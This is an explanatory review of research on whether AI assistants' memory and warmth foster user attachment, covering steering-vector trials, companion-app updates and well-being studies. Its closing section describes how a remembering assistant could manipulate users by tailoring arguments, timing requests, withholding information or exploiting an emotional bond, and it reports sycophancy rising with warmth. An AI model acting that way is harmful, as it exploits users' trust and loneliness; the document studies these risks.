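An assistant that remembers its users might gain their affection as well as their trust. In the sycophancy trials, many people preferred the assistant they felt understood them best, and a question such as "How did Tuesday's interview go?" can make people feel understood. Attachment here means an emotional bond with an assistant. Psychologists look for four signs of attachment between people, according to an article on AI companions from Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University: people stay close to the other party, feel distress at losing them, turn to them for comfort, and feel secure enough because of them to manage alone. Researchers disagree about whether a bond with software is the same thing.

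People who are attached to a chatbot have often told it about their private lives and picked one with a warm personality. Either of these could cause the attachment, as could memory or length of use, so an experiment has to vary memory, topic and manner separately.

### A month of conversations with a steered model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. About 91% of those who started the conversations stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ detectably between versions of the model.

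The researchers randomly assigned three things, including the topic. Some people discussed their health, careers and relationships, while others debated British policy with a model instructed to argue for each proposal.

The researchers also varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking means joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in the friendship. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, on pairs of warm and cold replies, and added it to the numbers that represent text inside the model. A multiplier, λ, set the vector's strength. The model was warmest at λ = +1 and coldest at λ = −1, and its original behavior was unchanged at λ = 0.

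Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. In simulated conversations, a user's request for less friendliness lowered the warmth of models with written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. Similar requests changed the steered model's warmth by less than 0.25 points.

The third was memory. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarized the facts, preferences and feelings the user had shared, the advice the model had given, and anything the model had said about its own identity, such as a name. For people in the memory group, the model received these summaries and instructions to use them. For everyone else, it started afresh each day.

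### What memory changed

Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100, participants whose AI had memory averaged 83.6 and those whose AI didn't averaged 33.0. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on their wellbeing, measured before and after the month with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact.

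Memory slightly changed how people saw the model. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, participants whose model had memory rated it 2.98 points closer to a friend (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 5.50), though the average participant still considered it more of a tool. Those with memory also said that AI assistants seemed 4.53 points more conscious (p = 0.004). That question was about how conscious AI seems in conversation, not whether it is conscious, so the answers don't show that memory persuaded anyone that AI has experiences.

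The friend ratings settled after the first week and showed no significant trends over the month. If accumulating memory gradually deepened the relationship, the gap between people whose assistant had memory and people whose assistant didn't should have widened as the summaries grew.

Every Friday, the researchers also measured four markers of attachment:

- separation distress, or sadness that the week's conversations were over
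- perceived understanding, which combined feeling connected, feeling understood and sensing that the AI knew what one was thinking
- reliance, which combined acting on what the AI had said with wishing to consult it between sessions
- self-disclosure, or comfort in sharing personal thoughts

Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of people's relationship with the model but mostly had null effects.

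These null results are more informative than those of smaller trials. If the groups with and without memory were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, three times as many as each group in Google DeepMind's five-day trial. In a simple comparison of two groups, that raises the chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10 from about 25% to about 60%. The two trials' results also agree where they overlap. In the five-day trial, closeness to the chatbot grew about equally with and without memory.

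### Manner and topic mattered more

The table shows the effects of memory, a relationship-seeking manner and emotional topics, in points on 100-point scales. The figures for manner compare the two warm versions of the model (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1).

| Rating | Memory | Warm rather than cold manner | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| More a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 | +5.72 |
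| AI seems conscious | +4.53 | +11.01 | +5.42 |
| Likeable | no significant effect | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Engaging | no significant effect | +7.40 | no significant effect |
| Helpful | no significant effect | no significant effect | −4.34 |

A warm manner also increased all four markers of attachment. Perceived understanding rose by 10.34 points, separation distress by 6.04, reliance by 2.71, and self-disclosure by 2.47. People felt closer to the warm model but did not find it more useful.

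Attachment and liking peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also had a language model rate the warmth of 100 commercial and open models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at λ = 0.28. Models had been getting warmer by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, so commercial assistants were approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

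The table makes manner look more important than it is for a company designing its assistant. Companies do decide whether to turn memory on, but few would choose between a model that claims to have feelings and one that avoids all friendliness. Making a moderately warm assistant a little warmer would have a smaller effect than 14 points.

Part of warmth's effect on attachment may also come from sycophancy, since people tend to like and trust a chatbot that takes their side. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than participants encountered. The trial can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy because the steering vector changed both.

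Emotional topics had their largest effect on reliance, which was 8.61 points higher than with political topics. The gap widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. Some of the gap comes from the questions used to measure reliance, because someone who has spent the week discussing a troubled marriage has more reason to wish she could consult the AI about her problems, and more advice to act on, than someone who has debated planning law. The same applies to self-disclosure, which was 6.66 points higher with emotional topics. Still, people with either topic were quite comfortable telling the model personal things. Self-disclosure averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions, well above the other markers.

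The importance of topic raises a doubt about the memory results, because memory probably matters more in some conversations than in others. Remembering that a user's father is ill could change a conversation about her week but would add little to a debate about environmental regulation. The paper's main statistical models estimate one average effect of memory across emotional and political conversations. If memory raised reliance by four points in the emotional conversations and not at all in the political ones, that average would be two points. Judging by the precision of the topic comparison, the trial would detect an effect of that size less than half the time. It could therefore have missed a moderate effect on people who confide in an assistant.

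### Feeling remembered by a model with no memory

Participants whose model had no memory still gave it an average of 33 out of 100 for seeming to remember them. Among these participants, the warm versions scored 13.2 points higher for personalization than the cold ones. A model that jokes with people and asks how they are can seem to know them, even if it retains nothing from earlier conversations.

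Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory had such small effects, since a warm model already seems personal without it. That can only be part of the explanation. Having memory made a difference of 50.6 points, almost four times the size of the illusion, so most people could tell whether the model remembered them. If feeling remembered strongly affected attachment, a difference that large should have revealed it.

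Based on the same figures, warmth probably does not raise the friend rating mainly by making people feel remembered. Memory raised the sense of being remembered by 50.6 points and the friend rating by only 2.98, or about 0.06 points for each point of feeling remembered. At that rate, the 13.2-point false sense of being remembered that warmth produced would raise the friend rating by about 0.8 points, but warmth raised it by 14.48. The calculation is rough because it assumes that a false impression of memory affects people as much as a correct one. Even if the false impression had five times the effect, most of the increase from warmth would remain unexplained.

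The illusion also makes surveys harder to interpret. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, for example, some people who rated a chatbot as personalized may have been responding to its friendliness. A company that made its assistant chattier could see its personalization scores rise and wrongly credit the memory feature.

### Liking it less but missing it more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually occur together, but a habitual gambler may keep going back to a game he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar difference between wanting and liking in people's feelings about the model.

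In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions had lost some of their appeal, and people had gradually come to like the cold ones better. Emotional conversations also lost their early advantage over political ones. A company that chooses between two versions of an assistant after one conversation with each will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy the warmer one a month later.

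Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with warmer models. That adds up to nearly six points from the first Friday to the last, about as much as the difference between a warm and a cold manner. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, so the growing distress did not come from a deepening sense of connection.

Most of the increase in distress came in the final week, which makes it harder to interpret. Participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". For the first three weeks, the conversations were stopping only until Monday, but on the last Friday participants were losing the model for good. They may have been no more attached than before, but facing a larger loss. Some may also have been sorry that a pleasant, paid routine was ending.

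The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool talked to the model in only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which corresponds to roughly 44% against 28%. This looks like an exposure effect, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

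For each participant in the month-long trial, the researchers then estimated whether liking and separation distress were rising or falling.

| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers interpret the 23% who liked the model less but felt sadder at parting as showing signs of dependency. This pattern was more common among users of warm models, with about one extra case for every 23 people. The difference grew to one extra case for every 11 people when comparing emotional conversations with a warm model to political conversations with a cold one.

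"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose feelings barely changed falls in the same category as someone who became distressed. The final week also raised everyone's separation distress. Clinicians would look for people who keep using something even though it harms their lives, and the trial found no effect of warmth on wellbeing.

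People who had used a warm model did say they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points, and emotional topics raised this likelihood by 7.50 points. In a talk titled *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a UK AI Security Institute researcher said the trial showed "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress". The paper makes the more cautious claim that people who were sadder at parting were also keener on future companionship, but someone who was lonely to begin with might report both. To demonstrate a loop, researchers would have to follow people after the study and see whether they actually used AI companions more and became more attached as a result.

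### Remembered experiences and forgotten corrections

An average effect close to zero could hide good and bad experiences of memory that cancel out. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*. They gave 19 people an emotional support companion called PAIR for 14 days. Users told it by voice or text about something that had happened, and it estimated how they felt and suggested ways to cope. It kept a record of recurring worries, the user's corrections and how earlier advice had turned out. Participants completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each.

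When the companion recalled earlier experiences, it seemed more personal to users. When it forgot a correction or repeated advice, they could see that it wasn't adapting to their circumstances. Forgetting a correction may be worse than having no memory at all, because the user took the trouble to explain and now has to do it again. Memory also raises expectations, since users don't expect a chatbot that starts afresh each day to know that breathing exercises didn't help last time.

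Participants rated conversations with the companion as increasingly helpful over the two weeks, whereas emotional conversations in the British trial became less helpful relative to political ones. PAIR was meant to learn from feedback which advice had worked, which may explain the difference. But Quan and colleagues gave all 19 people the same companion, so the improvement could equally have come from exposure, as people learned what to ask it for. Their messages became shorter over time, which fits either explanation.

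People felt understood when PAIR asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings. Whether they felt understood had little to do with how well its numerical estimates matched their own reports of their emotions. This agrees with the British finding that an assistant's manner accounts for much of the effect, though an assistant that remembers the situation can ask better questions about it. Quan and colleagues also cite research on CareCall, a service that makes public health check-in calls. In that research, long-term memory helped people feel familiar with the system and disclose more about their health.

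### Would a current assistant have a larger effect?

The British trial used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, because the researchers needed to change the model's internal numbers and couldn't do that with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They described it as far smaller than the leading models even at the time. They gave it memories as summaries and told it to use them, but a model of that generation may have done so clumsily or at the wrong moment. A current assistant can draw on whole past conversations and is better at judging when a detail is relevant, so its memory could have a larger effect on attachment. No trial of this size has tested a current assistant.

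The conversations also totaled less than three and a half hours per person. Some people spend much more time than that with companion apps, and most of the evidence on those relationships is observational.

The trial's fixed schedule also prevented memory from changing how often people used the model. Outside a trial, memory gives users a reason to stay with an assistant, because switching would mean explaining their lives all over again to a new one. Memory could therefore make users more attached by prolonging the relationship, even if it adds nothing to any single conversation.

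## What do companion apps show about long relationships with AI?

Companion apps are chatbot apps sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI users talk to characters that they or other users have created. Some people have talked to the same companion for months or years, much longer than the four-week British trial.

Companion apps also differ from general assistants because users often choose them for company and developers design them to encourage a bond. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) notes that subscribers can make their Replika companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and that roughly half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes several tactics that keep people from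 leaving, including companions that seem to need the user to check on them every day. Strong bonds on these apps therefore show what can happen under favorable conditions, but not how memory affects someone who asks ChatGPT about taxes.

Replika claims more than 42 million users, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month, over half of them under 24, according to Singapore Management University. People also use general assistants for company. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling in which 27% of Americans used chatbots, including ChatGPT, for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. These figures don't measure how many people have a long relationship with a chatbot, since someone who tried a companion once may count the same as someone who talks to one every night.

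### When an update changes the companion

The early evidence on long relationships comes from interviews. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 Replika users. The users' companions ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI models that could take in far less text at once than current ones. Interviews with so few people can't show how common such bonds were, but they do show that people could bond with chatbots much more limited than today's. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on altered and lost companions, reports that when updates or technical faults disrupted such relationships, users lost trust, felt that the companion was no longer itself, and grieved for the bond or gave it up.

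A larger disruption began in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before now asked to change the subject. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old behavior.

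De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts made on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After an update removed roleplay, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 per day, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The removal very probably caused the shift toward negative posts, because no similar shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

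By these counts, the negative share of all posts rose from about 25% to 38%. But total posts also quadrupled, from about 93 to 374 a day. The update may have prompted people who seldom posted to do so, so the increase does not measure how much a typical user's mood worsened.

In one of two surveys in the same paper, 101 people from Replika forums rated their relationship with their companion as closer, more supportive and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to brands and apps, which suggests they were unusually solitary.

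In the other survey, 120 users imagined that various things no longer existed. They rated how much they would mourn each loss at 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet, and 47 for a favorite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favorite app as to lose Replika, so the mourning scores seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a useful product. Still, a score of 47 for a brand suggests that people agree rather easily with statements about mourning.

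De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the Replika update with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports the results, which are based on 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

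The earlier paper's counts imply that Replika's starting figure was about 25%, not 13%, so the size of the increase seems to depend on how researchers classify the posts. De Freitas also acknowledges that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis.

The ChatGPT case is more informative about memory. ChatGPT stores memories separately from the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the switch to GPT-5 erased them. Yet users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic, so they seem to have missed the old model's manner.

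This fits research, cited by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that people judging whether someone is still the same person give more weight to changes in moral character or personality than to changes in memories. It also fits the British trial, in which a warm manner affected people's feelings about the model much more than memory did.

However, no update has erased a companion's memories while leaving its manner unchanged. The review of altered and lost companions describes grief and helplessness after mass account removals on Replika, but those users lost the companion along with its memories.

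Some users tried to get their old companion back. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from a campaign to save GPT-4o, in which people grieved for the model as they might for a friend who had died. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option, then set a final shutdown date of February 13, 2026. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), users responded to updates by writing instructions for how their companion should behave or by moving it to another company's platform. Users who switch platforms lose the old model but can take a written history with them, so memory may help them rebuild the relationship.

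### Trials of friendly conversation

Grief after an update shows that a user had formed a bond, but not what created it. In two experiments, people talked to chatbots regularly and researchers measured how they felt afterwards.

In the larger study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot for 28 days and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. According to the summary in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways.

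That result is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because the researchers assigned the version of the chatbot but participants chose how long to talk to it. Someone who was becoming lonelier might have talked more because of it. Fang and colleagues caution that heavy use alone can't explain the outcomes.

In the other experiment, described in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes each evening for five days. In another week, they kept a journal instead. About half did the conversations first. The students answered a questionnaire at the end of each week.

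| Rating | After talking to ChatGPT | After journaling | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy of AI (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | 0.74 |
| How alive AI seems (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Trust in AI (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.08 |
| Dependency on AI (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.61 | 0.11 |

The differences in empathy and in how alive AI seemed were statistically significant, but those in trust and dependency were not. Students could therefore find AI much more understanding without finding it noticeably more reliable, so warmth toward an assistant may not be a sign that people will defer to it.

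The null result for trust is weak evidence of no effect, though. With 52 people, an effect has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a real effect of 0.2 would usually go undetected. Students who talked to ChatGPT first may also have carried their new opinion of it into the journaling week, which would shrink any difference. And the questions were about AI in general, so increased trust in this particular chatbot might not have shown up in the answers.

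Students kept the same chat window open all week, which let ChatGPT draw on the previous evenings' conversations. But the experiment compared ChatGPT with a journal, so it can't separate the effect of that history from the effect of getting a reply.

### Are people with AI companions worse off?

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats, totaling 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

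Only 11.8% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were fiction, and a romantic scene with an invented character doesn't necessarily reflect an attachment to the chatbot.

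People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, by about half a standard deviation (β = −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was larger among people who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves. But heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, so the time people spend with a chatbot may matter less than why they use it.

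Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes a researcher as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The underlying survey can't establish that AI companions make people lonelier, because it did not follow people over time. Lonely people may be more likely to seek AI companions.

If lonely people are more likely to use companion apps, users could be much lonelier than non-users even if the apps don't change how anyone feels. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely and 10% of the others use an app. The app then has 90 lonely users and 70 others, so 56% of its users are lonely, compared with 25% of non-users.

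Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. But network size and the other characteristics they considered, such as age and gender, explained only about 3% of the variation in who did so. The study therefore didn't measure most of what leads people to seek companionship from a chatbot, and some of these unmeasured factors, such as depression or a recent breakup, could also lower well-being.

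Studies that follow people over time can help establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for companionship, and this use seemed to increase their loneliness over time. If both are true, chatbots do some harm, but a one-time survey will overstate it.

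Companion apps may lower well-being by taking time away from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being through reduced human contact. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined users' own accounts with a quasi-experiment, a comparison that resembles a trial but lacks random assignment. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, they concluded that companions comfort people at first but can later draw them away from important relationships.

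The randomized evidence is less worrying. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives but did not reduce their time with others. The British trial found no effect of warmth on well-being. However, both trials covered shorter periods, so they would not have shown harm that takes a year to develop.

### Who is most affected?

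Averages may hide large differences between people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and found that the same systems seemed to intensify whatever emotional state users were already in, which helped some and harmed others. The interviews can't rule out that these users would have fared the same without the AI.

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attachment style, a person's usual way of relating to people close to them. People high in attachment anxiety fear abandonment and want a lot of reassurance, while people high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness. The researchers surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analyzed 19,930 messages from the 105 whose chat histories were usable.

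Users with higher attachment anxiety were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT (β = 0.43), trusted it more (β = 0.27) and reported more changes in their behavior (β = 0.19). Users with higher attachment avoidance trusted it less (β = −0.15). Anxious users did not send more messages than others, so their greater trust is probably not just a result of more exposure to ChatGPT. They also were not detectably more worried about relying on it too much.

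The paper describes these behavior changes as adopting ChatGPT's suggestions, but only one of the three questions mentioned suggestions, and it was about writing style. The other two asked whether people learned or communicated differently. The study measured trust with a single question about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information, and it didn't test whether participants accepted wrong answers. It therefore identifies people who may be at higher risk of over-reliance, but doesn't show that they over-rely.

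These were also ordinary ChatGPT users. In a sample of messages from the most anxious users, 59% were requests for technical or homework help, but a few were requests for love or reassurance. So people with a strong need for reassurance may seek it from an assistant they opened for help with an essay.

*Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which more neurotic people, who are prone to worry and low mood, formed stronger bonds with chatbots. The bonds seemed to depend more on habit and trust than on deep feeling.

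People's reasons for using AI may predict problems better than their other characteristics. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. Problematic use, which people struggle to control and which interferes with their lives, was uncommon. The average score was 1.62 on a five-point scale, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. But people who had earlier said they used AI for company scored about half a point higher than those who had not, and so did people who had said they used it to escape their problems.

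Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while how often people used it accounted for 22%. For escape motives, emotional use accounted for 52% of the link and frequency for 17%.

These percentages probably exaggerate the role of emotional use. The questionnaire on problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is an emotional use. Participants also reported their emotional use and their problems in the same survey, so either could have come first.

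The follow-up also measured the trial's long-term effects, which few studies do. In the original experiment, some participants had to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others carried on as usual. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. This suggests the conversations had no large, lasting effect, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could have missed differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

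### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Wang and colleagues use "attachment" for a trait that people bring to all their relationships, whereas in the British trial it meant feelings about one chatbot. Someone can have high attachment anxiety and no bond with ChatGPT. Psychologists also disagree about whether bonds with chatbots count as attachment at all.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes Impram, Szabo and colleagues' critical review of 12 studies. The reviewers judge people's bonds with chatbots and robots by the four signs of attachment in attachment theory (closeness, comfort, distress at separation and security), which require more than liking a companion or using it often. They conclude that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't demonstrate attachment in this sense or a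 distinct behavioral addiction.

Other researchers, such as De Freitas, speak more readily of attachment to an AI, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes a framework from Harvard research for how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. Some of the four signs of attachment seem to be present. The posts that followed the Replika and GPT-5 updates are good evidence of distress at separation, and many users say they turn to a companion for comfort. Security that helps people manage on their own is much harder to demonstrate, since it would require evidence that having a companion helps people cope better when they are away from it.

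The reviewers lost the records of their original search and do not claim to have found every relevant study. The review covers work only up to 2025, so it leaves out De Freitas's comparison of the two updates. Still, "not demonstrated" seems a fair verdict on bonds that researchers have mostly measured with questionnaires about closeness.

The evidence for addiction is weaker. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes people absorbed in roleplay, relationships with companions, or endless questions and answers. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers examined 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared that they were. Some described anxiety when they tried to stop, and harm to their work or relationships. These are serious problems, but posts chosen because they mentioned addiction can't show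 how common it is.

Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure dependence. Of the 290 young adults whom Milton and colleagues surveyed, 74 considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots, yet as a group they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly meant that they used chatbots constantly and handed over tasks they had previously done themselves. Some felt their abilities were fading as a result. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, cites work that defines addiction to generative AI partly as excessive attachment. Researchers who use such a definition would count attachment as partial evidence of addiction.

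De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But he sees a risk that a company could hurt attached users by changing its product.

### What companion users can't show about memory

Companion users have the long shared histories with AI that trials lack, but their experiences provide little evidence about whether memory caused their attachment. Studies of these users did not randomly assign some companions to remember and others to forget. In ordinary use, companions have the most to remember about the people who have talked to them most, so the effect of memory is hard to separate from the effect of talking more.

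Attachment, like trust, can increase how much a companion remembers, because people tell more to a companion they have grown fond of. Researchers who compared users by how much their companions remembered would find that those whose companions remembered the most were also the most attached, even if memory had no effect on attachment.

People who stay with an app also differ from people who leave. Suppose 100 people try a companion app. Half rate their closeness to the companion at 2 on a seven-point scale and half at 6, for an average of 4. A year later, 10 of the less attached users and 40 of the more attached ones remain. Nobody's feelings have changed, but the average among remaining users is now 5.2. An interviewer who met only those 50 might conclude that a year of shared history had made them feel closer to the companion.

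The Replika and GPT-5 updates avoid part of this problem because users didn't choose when they happened, but the updates also changed how companions behaved. We could learn much more about memory from a software fault that erased the stored histories of a random group of users without changing the model.

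## Does knowing the user make an assistant better at manipulation?

A company that controls an assistant may want something from its users, such as a purchase, a vote or another hour in the app. Yazan and colleagues define persuasion as any change in attitude that results from a communication. When persuasion is open, people can tell that someone is trying to change their minds and can judge the reasons for themselves. Manipulation is influence that gets around this judgment by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness such as guilt, fear or loneliness.

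An assistant can manipulate someone without lying. Suppose it recommends a flash trigger to a diver because the manufacturer secretly pays for the recommendation. Everything it says about the trigger may be true, but she can't allow for a motive she doesn't know about. By contrast, an assistant that remembers her mistaken opinion and repeats it may mislead her without anyone intending to. Where manipulation begins matters because some laws prohibit it, but the boundary isn't sharp. A plea such as "don't leave me", for example, works through guilt even though it hides nothing.

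Memory could help a manipulator in four ways:

- **Tailoring arguments.** The assistant could choose the reasons most likely to convince a particular user.
- **Choosing the moment.** It could raise a subject when she is tired, lonely or short of money.
- **Selecting information.** It could leave out facts or options that would change her mind.
- **Using a bond as leverage.** It could make her feel that refusing would hurt or disappoint a companion she cares about.

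Researchers have studied tailoring far more than the others.

### Do tailored arguments persuade better?

Some of the evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive comes from advertising. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had OpenAI's models write messages for people with particular personalities. One iPhone ad was written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for them. In a study where people saw several ads in turn, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay about $33 more for the phone in the extraverts' ad.

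When 320 people each saw only one version of the ad, they still rated it as more effective if it matched their personality, but matching made no detectable difference to how much they would pay. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also found that people rated real political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality (*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*). Neither result shows that the ads changed anyone's decision.

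Telling people about the tailoring may not protect them. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for different personalities, but this did not detectably weaken the preference for matching ads. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reached a similar conclusion about pop-up warnings on political ads. But open tailoring can also backfire, as it did in the flood-barrier experiment when the assistant's tone was neutral.

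In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a political or social question for about ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

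That comparison changes two things at once, because GPT-4 differs from a human debater even when it knows nothing about the participant. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and without them. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07), which is not statistically significant.

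On the same scale as the 64.4%, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large benefit from tailoring or none.

Larger experiments have found little or no persuasive benefit from personalization. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's targeted and untargeted political messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

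The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and trained others using demographic and political details. They measured persuasion on a 100-point scale of agreement. The table compares personalization with other ways of making a model more persuasive, using the paper's baselines.

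| Change to the model | Persuasive effect before the change (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the user | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 (predicted) |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |

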